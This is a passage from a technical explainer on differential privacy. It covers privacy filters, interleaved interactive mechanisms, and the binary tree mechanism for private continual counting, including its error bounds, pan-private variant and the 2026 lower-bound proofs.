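for each release, where μ is now the largest change one record can cause and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the total reaches B, the result is approximately √(2B)-GDP. In simulations of 10 billion runs with one adaptive strategy, the approximation understated the privacy loss at q = 0.1. Even at q = 0.01 the error in the probabilities was about 0.0035, thousands of times a typical δ of 10⁻⁶. As with the Gaussian approximation in the previous section, this is not safe to use as a guarantee at ordinary sampling rates.

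### Filters that look at the outputs

All the filters so far use only the privacy parameters or trade-off functions of the releases. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, studied how much a filter could gain by also using the outputs. Suppose each release has a 99% chance of causing no privacy loss and a 1% chance of causing a small one. A filter that uses the outputs can continue until the first loss, which takes about 100 releases on average. A filter that uses only the mechanisms can't detect whether a loss has occurred and may have to stop much sooner. Taylor and colleagues proved that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

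But stopping rules based on outputs can easily break the guarantee, as their earlier paper *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) also warns. For example, the catastrophe mechanism from the first section causes no loss for a given person until it publishes that person's record, so a rule that continues while the loss so far is low would keep running it until then.

Taylor and colleagues found that random decisions can also help. In some sequences, the budget permits a risky release only with a certain probability. A deterministic filter may be unable to produce that probability, so it must block the release and everything after it. A filter that decides at random, with the right probability, can sometimes allow the release and continue.

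### Interleaving queries to several systems

The employer's and insurer's query systems are interactive mechanisms: each answers a series of questions, and its privacy guarantee covers the whole series, whatever strategy the analyst uses to choose them. The usual theorems would apply with little change if the analyst finished with one system before starting the other, but the martingale argument doesn't apply directly when the analyst moves back and forth. The guarantee limits the privacy loss from the whole series of answers, not from each answer.

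Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that interleaving does not weaken the overall privacy guarantee when every system satisfies pure differential privacy. They showed that a single randomised response, drawn at the start, can simulate an entire conversation with such a system. This is harder than simulating a single release, because the same simulation must work for every questioning strategy, including one that depends on answers from other systems. With this simulation, everything the analyst sees from k systems is post-processing of k randomised responses, whatever the order of the questions, so the exact formula still applies. For 100 interleaved systems with ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is again 4.77 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

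For approximate differential privacy, Vadhan and Wang proved only a weaker bound. They replaced x with x′ in one system at a time and obtained the group privacy formula, with k systems in place of g changed records. For ten systems with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ each, this formula gives a total δ of about 0.013, while basic composition for ordinary releases gives 0.00001.

Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, and Vadhan and Zhang (2023) closed this gap by showing that interleaving does not weaken the privacy guarantee under any of the common definitions, including approximate and Rényi differential privacy. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) relies on this result to let an analyst alternate between ordinary releases and the accuracy-first methods described earlier.

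An analyst may also choose the privacy parameters of interactive systems along the way. Haney and colleagues showed that this case reduces to fully adaptive composition of ordinary releases, so a valid filter for ordinary releases also works when the analyst interleaves queries to these systems.

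## How does the binary tree mechanism release a running count?

The binary tree mechanism adds noise to the totals of certain intervals of a stream, then adds up a few of these noisy totals to get each running count. The typical error of a count is of order log^1.5 T, where T is the number of steps. The two most obvious private methods have errors of order T and √T.

### Two simple methods and a compromise

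The simple method described earlier adds fresh noise to every published count. The first entry affects all T counts, so the error is of order T under basic composition, or √T under advanced composition with a small δ.

The other simple method adds noise to each entry as it arrives and publishes the running total of the noisy entries. Changing one entry affects only one noisy value, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough, and adding up the noisy values is post-processing. But after t steps the total contains t independent noise draws, with a combined standard deviation of √(2t)/ε, or about 45 after 1,024 steps at ε = 1.

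Roth (2011), in *Streaming Algorithms*, treats both methods as ways of adding noise to sums over stretches of the stream. If each entry belongs to at most m of these sums, each sum needs Laplace noise of scale m/ε. If each published count adds up at most ℓ of the noisy sums, its standard deviation is at most

√2 · m · √ℓ / ε.

Adding fresh noise to every count gives m = T and ℓ = 1, while adding noise to every entry gives m = 1 and ℓ = T. A better method keeps both m and ℓ small.

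The two-level counter divides the stream into blocks. It adds noise to every entry and to the total of every block, so each entry contributes to two noisy sums (m = 2). To publish a count, it adds the noisy totals of the completed blocks to the noisy entries that have arrived since. *Differentially Private Synthetic High-dimensional Tabular Stream* (2024) gives √T as the best block size, which makes the error of order T^(1/4). For 1,024 steps and blocks of 32, a count uses at most 62 noisy sums, and the standard deviation at ε = 1 is about 22.

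### Intervals of lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on

The binary tree mechanism uses about log T levels instead of two. If T is not a power of 2, we round it up to the next one. Each of the h = 1 + log₂ T levels divides the stream into intervals of equal length. The intervals at the lowest level are single entries, and their length doubles at each level until one interval covers the whole stream. The intervals form a binary tree because each interval longer than 1 consists of two intervals from the level below.

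For T = 8 there are four levels:

- Length 1: [1], [2], [3], [4], [5], [6], [7], [8]
- Length 2: [1–2], [3–4], [5–6], [7–8]
- Length 4: [1–4], [5–8]
- Length 8: [1–8]

The mechanism then works as follows.

1. When the last entry of an interval arrives, add up the interval's entries and add one draw of noise. Reuse this noisy sum whenever a count needs it.
2. At step t, write t as a sum of distinct powers of 2, which are the positions of the 1s in its binary form.
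3. Split the steps from 1 to t into intervals of those lengths, with the longest first.
4. Add up the noisy sums of these intervals and publish the result.

For example, 7 = 4 + 2 + 1, so the count at step 7 uses [1–4], [5–6] and [7]. Ordering the intervals from longest to shortest ensures that they all belong to the tree, because each one then starts after a number of entries that is a multiple of its length, as the tree's intervals do.

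The table shows all eight steps, with the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1. Each noisy sum has Laplace noise of scale h/ε = 4.

| Step t | Binary form | Noisy sums added | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | [1] | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0010 | [1–2] | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0011 | [1–2] + [3] | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0100 | [1–4] | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0101 | [1–4] + [5] | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0110 | [1–4] + [5–6] | 8.0 |
| 7 | 0111 | [1–4] + [5–6] + [7] | 9.8 |
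| 8 | 1000 | [1–8] | 5.7 |

Suppose the stream is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The true sums of [1–4], [5–6] and [7] are 3, 1 and 0. If their noise draws are 2.5, −4 and 1.5, the mechanism publishes 2.5 at step 6 and 4 at step 7, although the true count is 4 at both steps. At step 8 it switches to [1–8], which has a true sum of 5 and its own noise. If that noise is −3, the published count falls to 2 even though the true count has risen. With only eight steps, the noise is larger than most of the counts, so the tree is useful only for much longer streams.

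Seven of the fifteen intervals never appear in the table. For example, no count uses [3–4], because [1–4] is complete as soon as [3–4] is. *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) notes that storing only the left interval of each pair is enough. In the example, that leaves seven intervals plus [1–8] for the final step.

Dwork et al. and Chan et al. independently introduced the mechanism in 2010. Dwork et al. started with a less accurate algorithm. They credit several people, including Ilya Mironov, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, with suggesting something close to the final version, based on the Bentley–Saxe method for making fixed data structures updatable. According to *Count on Your Elders* (2024), other researchers independently proposed similar constructions. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) uses the name "tree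 aggregation" for the version with Gaussian noise.

### Why the whole sequence is private

Intervals of the same length don't overlap, so exactly one interval at each level contains step i. Changing the stream entry x_i therefore affects at most h interval sums, each by at most 1. The list of all interval sums has L1 sensitivity Δ₁ = h and L2 sensitivity Δ₂ = √h.

Adding Laplace noise of scale h/ε to each sum makes the whole list of noisy sums ε-differentially private. The mechanism computes every published count from this list without using the data again, so by the post-processing theorem all T counts together are also ε-differentially private.

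The composition rules give the same privacy guarantee. Within one level, each noisy sum is (ε/h)-private and the intervals are disjoint, so the whole level is (ε/h)-private by parallel composition. Basic composition over the h levels gives a total of ε.

For ρ-zCDP, the mechanism adds Gaussian noise instead. Since ρ = Δ₂²/(2σ²) and Δ₂² = h, the noise on each interval's count has variance σ² = h/(2ρ).

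The averaging attack on the flu site worked because every output had fresh noise. With the tree, an attacker can still average or subtract outputs, but every result comes from the same list of noisy sums. In the example, subtracting the count at step 6 from the count at step 7 gives the noisy value of [7], which has noise of scale 4.

This proof assumes that the stream is fixed in advance. In practice, published counts may influence later entries. In *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, Raskhodnikova and colleagues give the example of a city that changes its social distancing policy in response to private estimates of COVID cases, which affects the number of new cases. Two streams that at first differ in one entry could then differ in many later ones.

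They proved that the tree mechanism remains private when an adversary chooses each entry after seeing the earlier outputs. At one step, the adversary supplies two possible entries and tries to determine which one the mechanism used. Only h interval sums contain that step. A simulator without access to the choice between the two entries can calculate all the other sums itself and obtain these h from a Gaussian mechanism that has access to it. Each of the h answers is (ρ/h)-zCDP, so by adaptive composition everything the adversary sees is ρ-zCDP.

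### How large the errors are

A count uses one noisy sum for each 1 in the binary form of t. The worst case is t = T − 1, which has log₂ T = h − 1 ones. Each Laplace draw has variance 2h²/ε², so the standard deviation at that step is

√2 · h · √(h − 1) / ε,

which is of order log^1.5 T / ε.

The table compares the methods at their least accurate step, with ε = 1. The Gaussian rows use δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Method | T = 1,024 | T = 2²⁰ (about a million) |
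|---|---|---|
| Fresh Laplace noise on every count | 1,448 | 1.5 million |
| Fresh Gaussian noise on every count | 135 | 4,300 |
| Laplace noise on every entry | 45 | 1,448 |
| Two-level counter, Laplace noise | 22 | 128 |
| Binary tree, Laplace noise | 49 | 133 |
| Binary tree, Gaussian noise | 44 | 87 |

At 1,024 steps, the Laplace tree is slightly worse than adding noise to every entry. It is better from 2,048 steps on, and after a million steps its standard deviation is less than a tenth as large. The two-level counter is still slightly more accurate than the Laplace tree at a million steps, but its error grows faster. At 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), its standard deviation is 724, compared with 240 for the tree.

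The error also varies a lot from one step to the next. With Laplace noise and T = 1,024, the standard deviation is about 47 at step 511, which needs nine noisy sums, and about 16 at step 512, which needs only one. On average, half the binary digits of t are 1s. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) accordingly gives a squared error of about 2(log₂ T)³/ε² at the worst step and half that on average. Later refinements of the tree have much smaller constants.

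### The largest error over the whole stream

Harrison and Leeman bound the maximum error using the total noise N_t in the count at step t, which is a sum of at most h independent Laplace draws of scale b = h/ε. For a single draw Z, the averages of e^(Z/(2b)) and e^(−Z/(2b)) are both 4/3. Because the draws are independent, the averages of e^(N_t/(2b)) and e^(−N_t/(2b)) are at most (4/3)^h.

The largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Adding up both averages over all T steps therefore gives

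E[ max_t e^(|N_t|/(2b)) ] ≤ 2T · (4/3)^h.

The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so taking logarithms gives

E[ max_t |N_t| ] ≤ 2b · ( ln(2T) + h · ln(4/3) ).

Both terms in the brackets are of order log T, and so is h in b = h/ε. The maximum error is therefore of order log² T / ε. For T = 1,024 and ε = 1, the bound is about 237.

The 2010 papers gave a larger bound, of order log^2.5 T / ε. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) point out in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that the improvement to log² T came from a more careful analysis of the same algorithm. A sum of many independent Laplace draws has lighter tails than a single draw, so allowing for noise of order √log T standard deviations is enough to cover all T counts at once. Dwork and colleagues had allowed for about log T standard deviations, which is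 the right amount for a single draw.

The difference is large in practice. *Differentially Private Quantiles with Smaller Error* (2025) gives an explicit bound from the closer analysis. With probability at least 1 − β, every error is at most

(h/ε) · √(8 ln(2T/β)) · max( √h, √ln(2T/β) ).

For T = 1,024, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, this is about 336. The 2010 theorem of Dwork and colleagues gives a limit of over 3,700, which is useless because the true count cannot exceed 1,024.

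With Gaussian noise, N_t is itself normally distributed, with variance at most hσ². The same argument gives

E[ max_t |N_t| ] ≤ σ · √(2h · ln(2T)).

Since σ = √(h/(2ρ)), this is of order log^1.5 T / √ρ. For small ε, ρ can be about ε²/(4 ln(1/δ)) under the conversion from zCDP, so the maximum error is of order log^1.5 T · √log(1/δ) / ε. For T = 1,024, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 181, compared with 237 for Laplace noise.

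The Gaussian rate is lower than the Laplace rate only if δ is fairly large. If δ is 1/T or less, √log(1/δ) is at least √log T, so the Gaussian rate is no better than log² T / ε. Its constant factor can still be smaller. For a million steps with δ = 10⁻⁹, the Gaussian tree has a worst-step standard deviation of about 113, while the Laplace tree has 133 and needs no δ. Researchers proved in 2026 that no private mechanism can beat the lower of the two growth rates, except by blocking when ε is very small.

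### Memory

The mechanism doesn't need to store the whole tree. At step 7 in the example, it holds only the sums of [1–4], [5–6] and [7]. When x₈ arrives, it adds x₈ to the exact values of these three sums to get the sum of [1–8], adds new noise, and deletes the three earlier sums. Roth gives this algorithm, which keeps at most one exact sum and one noisy sum per level, or about 21 pairs of numbers for a stream of a million entries.

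The running time is also low. *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (Jacobsen and Fawaz, 2025) lists the mechanism's total time for t outputs as proportional to t and its memory as order log t.

### When the length of the stream is unknown

The noise scale h/ε depends on T, but an organisation monitoring an epidemic doesn't know how long the monitoring will last. If it guesses too low and keeps adding levels to the tree, the total privacy loss exceeds ε. If it guesses too high, it adds more noise than necessary. For example, if a flu site allows for a million steps, the noise in its count at step 1,023 has a standard deviation of about 94, rather than 49.

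A limit on privacy loss that resets after a short period can hide a growing total loss. Jacobsen and Fawaz report that other researchers examined Apple's collection of user data and found that the software guaranteed privacy within a single day, but each user's total privacy loss could grow without limit over time.

Chan and colleagues solved the problem with a hybrid mechanism that starts a new, larger tree each time the stream doubles in length. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) describes a simple version that divides the stream into steps 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on. It uses half the privacy budget for a noisy total of each completed part and the other half for a tree inside the current part. To publish a count, the mechanism adds the noisy totals of the completed parts to the current tree's output. Each entry affects one total and one tree,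 so the overall guarantee is ε however long the stream continues.

The growth rates stay the same, with the current step t in place of T, but the constants are worse. At step 1,022 with ε = 1, the hybrid's noise has a standard deviation of about 85. Most of this noise comes from the tree, so splitting the privacy budget equally is wasteful. Giving the tree 82% of the budget lowers the standard deviation to about 57.

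Jacobsen and Fawaz criticise this approach because its error jumps when a new part begins and the extra terms can matter for streams of realistic length. Their method avoids the jumps by correlating the noise differently. Its variance grows only slightly faster than log² t, but its memory use is proportional to t.

The two-level counter also has a version for streams of unknown length. *Differentially Private Synthetic High-dimensional Tabular Stream* divides the stream into parts of 4, 9, 16, ... steps, and divides those parts into blocks of 2, 3, 4, ... steps, respectively. The block sizes don't depend on the data, so each entry still affects only two noisy sums. After 1,014 steps, the count contains 104 block totals and has a standard deviation of about 29 at ε = 1. This standard deviation is smaller than the hybrid tree's, but it grows with the cube root of t.

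### Grouping entries into blocks

An organisation that can tolerate slightly outdated counts can group the stream into blocks of B entries and run the tree on the block totals. The published count then changes only at the end of each block, so it can miss up to B − 1 events in the unfinished block. But grouping also removes the lowest levels of the tree, so each remaining sum needs less noise.

Harrison and Leeman use blocks of about 1/ε entries for pure privacy, so the error from the delay is no larger than the noise a single private count would need. With T = 2²⁰ and ε = 0.01, blocks of 100 reduce the number of levels from 21 to 14 and the worst-step standard deviation from about 13,300 to about 7,100. The delay adds an error of at most 99.

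Blocking changes the maximum error from order log² T / ε to order log²(εT) / ε. The two bounds grow at the same rate unless ε is close to 1/T, so Harrison and Leeman describe blocking as an improvement only when privacy is very strong. Blocking can still improve the constant factors at ordinary values of ε. With T = 1,024 and ε = 1, blocks of 16 lower the worst-step standard deviation from 49 to about 24 but add a delay error of at most 15.

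Block boundaries can also depend on the data if the mechanism chooses them privately. This helps when events are rare, such as when a site records every second but receives only a few reports an hour. *Differential Privacy on Dynamic Data* (2022) describes private partitioning, which closes a block once a noisy test indicates that it contains enough events. Each block then contains at most on the order of log T / ε events, and the number of blocks is at most proportional to n, the number of events. With rare events, a tree over these blocks has far fewer entries than one over all T steps.

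For fixed privacy parameters, Bairaktari and colleagues give the resulting error as order log T + log² n, or order n if smaller. With T = 1,000,000 steps and n = 1,000 events, log T + log² n is about 120 in base-2 logarithms, compared with about 400 for log² T. These figures ignore constants, so they don't predict the actual errors.

### Protecting the mechanism's memory

The privacy proof covers what the mechanism publishes but not what it stores. After the first visit to the flu site, the mechanism's memory contains the exact value of x₁. Anyone who broke into the server or subpoenaed its contents could read that value. Dwork and colleagues note that the H1N1 site's privacy statement allowed disclosure when the law required it.

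They therefore designed their 2010 counter to be pan-private, which means that the stored state is private as well as the outputs. Formally, for any single intrusion, the stored state and the full sequence of outputs must together satisfy the ε inequality. The algorithm uses the same intervals as the ordinary tree, apart from the one that covers the whole stream, but it uses the noise differently:

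1. Before the stream starts, set a stored count to a Laplace draw of scale h/ε instead of zero.
2. Add each new entry to the stored count.
3. When an interval begins, draw its noise from the same distribution. Keep the draw in memory until the interval ends, then delete it.
4. At each step, publish the stored count plus the noise of every interval that contains the current step.

Every output contains h noise draws, one from the initial count and one from each of the log₂ T interval lengths. For T = 1,024 and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 52 at every step, compared with at most 49 for the ordinary tree.

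The proof shows that small changes in the noise can hide a change in the data. Take T = 8, and suppose that x₆ changes from 1 to 0 and an intruder reads the memory after step 7. Raising the initial noise by 1 keeps the stored count the same from step 6 onwards, but makes the outputs at steps 1 to 5 too high by 1. Lowering the noise of [1–4] and [5] by 1 corrects those outputs. The mechanism deleted both draws before the intrusion, so the intruder sees the same memory and outputs as if x₆ were still 1.

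In general, at most h draws have to change by 1. Each change alters the probability density by a factor of at most e^(ε/h), so the total factor is at most e^ε. If the intrusion comes before the changed entry, the adjustment applies to the draws for intervals that cover the rest of the stream, which the mechanism has not made yet.

This protection covers only one intrusion. Someone who reads the stored count twice can subtract the two values and learn exactly how many events happened in between. *Improved Pan-Private Stream Density Estimation* (2021) points out that an organisation that knows about an intrusion, such as a subpoena, can randomise the stored state again before continuing.

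Protecting against repeated secret intrusions leads to much larger errors. *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (2019) shows that any algorithm with pure pan-privacy against two intrusions can be converted into one with local privacy, where people randomise their own data before the organisation receives it. The simple method of adding noise to every entry is already locally private if visitors' own devices add the noise. Its error is of order √T, and Dwork and colleagues proved that a counter must have an error of at least this order if an intruder can read its memory after every step.

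## Is the binary tree mechanism's error the smallest possible?

Under pure privacy, the binary tree mechanism's maximum error is the smallest possible up to a constant factor, so another method might still have an error several times smaller. In 2026, two groups of researchers proved that no counter's maximum error can grow more slowly than log² T / ε, which is the tree's rate. For the previous 16 years, the best lower bound on the maximum error had been of order log T.

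### The 2010 lower bound

Dwork and colleagues stated in 2010 that any private counter must have an error of at least order log T, even at ε = 1. They left the proof out of the published paper, but Harrison and Leeman describe the streams it uses. The proof is a packing argument, which finds many streams that need different outputs, then uses privacy to show that the outputs can't differ enough.

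Divide the T steps into T/B blocks of length B. Let stream j have ones throughout block j and zeros everywhere else. Suppose that on each of these streams, a counter has at least a 50% chance of keeping all its errors below B/2. Let G_j be the set of output sequences whose errors on stream j are all below B/2.

1. No output sequence can belong to two of these sets. Take two of the streams and look at the step where the earlier of their two blocks ends. One stream has a true count of B there and the other has a true count of 0, and no number is less than B/2 away from both.
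2. Stream j differs from the all-zero stream in B entries. By group privacy, the counter's output on the all-zero stream falls in G_j with probability at least e^(−Bε)/2.
3. The sets don't overlap, so these T/B probabilities add up to at most 1:

(T/B) · e^(−Bε)/2 ≤ 1, which means Bε ≥ ln(T/(2B)).

So B must be at least of order log T / ε. For example, with T = 2²⁰, ε = 1 and B = 10, the left-hand side of the first inequality would be about 2.4, which is impossible. Therefore, on at least one of these streams, the maximum error is 5 or more with probability at least 1/2, so its average is at least 2.5. The upper bound for the Laplace tree from the previous section is about 865, which left a large gap between the two bounds.

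These streams can't give a much better bound, because each contains only about log T / ε events, and the private partitioning method from the previous section has an error of order log T on such streams when ε is fixed. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* that a stream with at most n events requires an error of order log T, or n if that is smaller. A stronger lower bound needs streams with many more events. According to Harrison and Leeman, *Count on Your Elders* was the first paper to use random streams, in which about half the entries are ones, but its bound was also of order log T.

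### What was still unknown

In 2023, Henzinger, Upadhyay and Upadhyay proved that under approximate privacy, with a fixed ε and a small fixed δ, the smallest possible mean squared error is of order log² T.

Bairaktari and colleagues sketch a way to prove this lower bound for noise that doesn't depend on the data. Suppose an attacker knows every entry of the stream except x_i. Subtracting the known entries from the published counts leaves noise at every step, plus x_i from step i onwards. The attacker estimates x_i with a weighted sum of these T values. The estimate is private only if its noise has variance at least on the order of 1/ε².

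This applies to every entry, and the attacker can use different weights for each one. If the T lists of weights are at right angles to one another and have length 1, the squared noise in the T weighted sums adds up to no more than the total squared noise in the counts. With the right weights, x_i typically contributes a signal of order log T. The total squared noise must then be of order T log² T / ε², or log² T / ε² per step.

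For the maximum error, a gap remained even under approximate privacy. This table shows what was known before July 2026 for a fixed ε.

| Error measure | Privacy | Lower bound | Tree mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum error | Pure | log T | log² T |
| Maximum error | Approximate, fixed δ | log T | log^1.5 T |
| Mean squared error | Pure | log² T | log³ T |
| Mean squared error | Approximate, fixed δ | log² T | log² T |

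The lower bound in the second row was for a slightly larger quantity, the square root of the expected squared maximum error.

### How noise builds up down a tree

In July 2026, Bairaktari and Larsen proved that the maximum error is at least of order log^1.5 T / max(ε, δ). This matches the Gaussian tree's growth with T when ε and δ are fixed and δ is small. With Dahl, they later proved a lower bound of order log² T / ε for pure privacy, which matches the Laplace tree.

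They first show that it is enough to study counters whose noise doesn't depend on the data. From any (ε, δ)-private counter for T entries, they construct one with data-independent noise for a shorter stream of about εT / (2 ln(1/δ′)) entries. The new counter's error is no larger, and it is (2ε, e^ε·δ + δ′)-private for any δ′. With T = 2²⁰, ε = 0.5 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the shorter stream has about 18,700 entries, so log₂ of the stream length falls only from 20 to about 14.

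The next step is to divide the stream into halves, quarters and so on, as in the tree mechanism. Define the spread of an interval as the largest noise value in it minus the smallest. The spread of an interval equals

- the average of the spreads of its two halves,
- plus half the difference between the largest values in the two halves,
- plus half the difference between the smallest values in the two halves.

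For example, suppose the noise at four steps is 1, −1, 3 and 2. The two halves have spreads of 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Their largest values differ by 2 and their smallest by 3, and half the sum of these differences is 2.5. Adding 1.5 and 2.5 gives 4, which is the spread of all four values, 3 − (−1).

Suppose someone knows the pattern of the noise within each half, but not how far the whole right half is shifted up or down relative to the left. Let r be the average error of their best prediction of this shift. Bairaktari and colleagues call this error the residual noise. On average, the largest values in the two halves differ by at least r, and so do the smallest values. The spread therefore grows by at least r at each level. Over the whole stream, the spread is at least the sum of the residual noise along an average path down the tree, and the maximum error is at least half the spread.

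In the Gaussian tree, each interval has independent noise with a standard deviation of order √log T, so knowing the noise in the smaller intervals doesn't help to predict it. Over log T levels, this unpredictable noise adds up to order log^1.5 T.

To prove the same for every private counter, Bairaktari and Larsen show that low residual noise would let an attacker learn an entry x_i. The attacker predicts the shift at each level and subtracts the prediction from the observed value. At many levels, the difference is x_i plus the residual noise. Combining about log T levels reduces the noise from r to roughly r/√log T. Privacy requires the combined noise to be at least of order 1/ε, so r must be at least of order √log T / ε.

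This sketch leaves out two difficulties. First, the noise at different levels may be correlated, so averaging might not reduce it for a particular entry. The proof again uses orthogonal weights, and shows that correlated noise cannot protect all the entries at once. Second, the unknown x_i also affects the counts inside its own half, so the attacker can't work out the noise there. The proof therefore moves down the tree two levels at a time. If x_i is in the second or fourth quarter of an interval, the attacker predicts the shift from the first and third quarters, where x_i doesn't disturb the pattern.

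For pure privacy, the final step is a stronger attack. The stream is empty except for a change of size D, about 16 times the residual noise, at an unknown position. The attacker searches down the tree for this change. At each level with low residual noise, the noisy count indicates the wrong branch with probability at most 1/16. The attacker follows the indicated branch with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4.

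Compared with tossing a fair coin, a correct indication multiplies the chance of staying on the right path by 1.5, and a wrong one only halves it, so a single mistake doesn't end the search. Since correct indications are much more common, the attacker's chance of finding the position is e^(c·log T) times that of a random guess, for some constant c > 0.

On the all-zero stream, the search has nothing to find, and its probabilities of ending at each position add up to 1. Group privacy allows the probabilities on the two streams to differ by a factor of at most about e^(εD). So D and the residual noise must both be of order log T / ε. Adding up the noise over log T levels gives log² T / ε.

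The new lower bound for approximate privacy also limits how much a known error bound for general sets of sums can be improved. That error bound depends on the set's hereditary discrepancy. Suppose an opponent removes some entries, and we then set each remaining entry to 1 or −1 to keep every sum in the set as close to zero as possible. The hereditary discrepancy is the largest absolute sum that remains when the opponent makes this as hard as possible. For running sums it is 1, because we can alternate the signs of the remaining entries. For fixed ε and δ, a known general method answers any m sums with a maximum error of order log^1.5 m times their hereditary discrepancy. Running sums need an error this large by the new lower bound, so no general bound of this form can have a smaller power of the logarithm.

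### The optimal rate for every ε and δ

Harrison and Leeman posted their proof in September 2026 and revised it in November. They found the smallest possible growth rates of the maximum error and the mean squared error for all ε up to 1 and all δ up to 1/4. In this table, C is a large constant, and the first three rows apply when T · max(ε, δ) is at least C.

| Privacy parameters | Maximum error | Mean squared error | Optimal mechanism |
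|---|---|---|---|
| δ ≤ 1/T | log²(Tε) / ε | log³(Tε) / ε² | Laplace tree with blocks of 1/ε |
| 1/T < δ ≤ ε/2 | log^1.5(Tε) · √log(ε/δ) / ε | log²(Tε) · log(ε/δ) / ε² | Gaussian tree with blocks of 1/ε |
| ε/2 < δ ≤ 1/4 | log^1.5(Tδ) / δ | log²(Tδ) / δ² | Gaussian tree with blocks of 1/δ |
| T · max(ε, δ) < C | T | T² | Publish 0 at every step |

The largest expected squared error at any single step grows at the same rate as the mean squared error. The ordinary tree without blocks also has these growth rates unless max(ε, δ) is close to 1/T.

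The first row matters most in practice, because the usual advice is to keep δ well below one over the number of people. In this range, the Laplace tree's error grows at the optimal rate even if the counter only has to satisfy approximate privacy. The same is true for any δ up to a fixed negative power of T, such as 1/√T.

A small δ makes advanced composition possible, but advanced composition becomes useful only after roughly ln(1/δ) releases, and the tree composes only one release per level. With δ = 1/T and a million steps, ln(1/δ) is about 14 and the tree has 21 levels. Both numbers grow at the same rate, so the advantage of advanced composition doesn't grow with T. The lower bound shows that no other mechanism avoids this limit.

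In the last row, the privacy requirement is so strict that the output can hardly depend on the data. With ε = 1/T and δ = 0, changing every entry from 0 to 1 alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e. The true final count changes from 0 to T, so the counter must often be wrong by at least T/2 on one of the two streams.

For a fixed ε and δ ≤ 1/T, Harrison and Leeman show that some stream produces both a maximum error of order log² T and a mean squared error of order log³ T with probability at least 1 − T^(−c), for some constant c > 0. A counter therefore can't avoid these bounds by being accurate in most runs and very inaccurate in a few.

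Both groups' bounds hold in the offline setting, where the counter receives the whole stream before it publishes anything. They also cover an ordinary counter, since it can run offline by ignoring the later entries. Waiting until the end of the flu season to publish the daily running counts would therefore not improve the error's growth rate, because the error comes from publishing all of those counts.

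### How the four-way tree proof works

Harrison and Leeman's proof combines the flipped block of the packing argument with random streams. Here is the setup for pure privacy:

1. Divide the stream into 4^H blocks of B entries. For each block, toss a fair coin and fill the whole block with either ones or zeros. This is the real stream.
2. Choose one block J at random and flip all its entries to make a second stream, the decoy.
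3. Run the counter on the real stream. Give an attacker the outputs and the decoy, and ask which block is different.

The attacker subtracts the decoy's true running counts from the outputs and divides the result by B. If the counter made no errors, this would give 0 at every step before block J. At every step after it, this would give 1 if block J contains ones in the real stream and −1 if it contains zeros. The counter's errors, also divided by B, partly hide this jump.

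To look for the jump, the attacker uses a tree in which each interval splits into four quarters. Let d₁₃ be the average value in the third quarter minus the average in the first, and let d₂₄ be the average in the fourth minus the average in the second. If the jump is upwards, the quarters receive these scores:

| Quarter | Score | Value of the comparison if J is in this quarter and there are no errors | Resulting score |
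|---|---|---|---|
| First | ½ − d₂₄ | 0 | ½ |
| Second | d₁₃ − ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Third | d₂₄ − ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Fourth | ½ − d₁₃ | 0 | ½ |

For example, if J is in the second quarter, the first quarter lies before the jump and the third lies after it, so d₁₃ = 1. If J is in the first quarter, the second and fourth both lie after the jump, so d₂₄ = 0. The score for J's own quarter never uses the values inside that quarter, where the jump is only partly complete. A tree with two branches would have no separate pair of intervals to compare.

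The four scores always sum to zero. The attacker limits each score to the range from −a to a, for some a > 1, and adds the scores on the path from the top of the tree to each block. Since the jump may be downward, the attacker also calculates the scores with the signs of d₁₃ and d₂₄ reversed, and keeps the larger total for each block.

**If the counter is accurate, block J gets a high score.** With no errors, the score is H/2. Errors add or subtract something at each level, but J is random and independent of the errors, so these amounts behave like a random walk with an average of zero. Over H levels, they typically add up to at most about a√H.

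Errors can also push a score past the limit a, which removes part of the ½ that J should gain at that level. This requires the errors in two quarters to differ by an amount of order aB. Whenever the errors in the quarters are far apart, the spread of the whole interval is larger than the average spread of its quarters. These increases can't add up to more than the spread over the whole stream, which is at most twice the maximum error. If R is the expected maximum error, Harrison and Leeman obtain

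Pr[J scores at least H/4] ≥ 1 − 4a/√H − 4R/(BH(a − 1)).

For the maximum error, their proof uses the midpoint between the largest and smallest values in each quarter instead of the average.

**Privacy keeps the score of block J low.** Suppose the counter runs on the decoy instead of the real stream. The attacker's subtraction then leaves only the counter's errors, with no jump. The decoy also reveals nothing about J, because flipping a block of a random stream gives another random stream. The total for J is therefore the result of a random walk with an average of zero, and it reaches H/4 with probability at most 2e^(−H/(32a²)). The real stream differs from the decoy in B entries, so group privacy gives

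Pr[J scores at least H/4] ≤ 2e^(Bε − H/(32a²)).

Both inequalities must hold. Setting a = 2 and B = H/(256ε), and ignoring rounding, we get

R ≥ (H² / (1024ε)) · (1 − 8/√H − 2e^(−H/256)).

For a long enough stream, the second factor is close to 1. Since H is of order log(Tε), the maximum error is at least of order log²(Tε) / ε.

The packing argument uses blocks of about the same length but gives only an error of order B, because an error of B/2 is enough to hide a single block. Here, the counter's errors must mislead the attacker at a constant fraction of the H levels. Each of these levels requires a difference of order B, and the differences add up to order BH.

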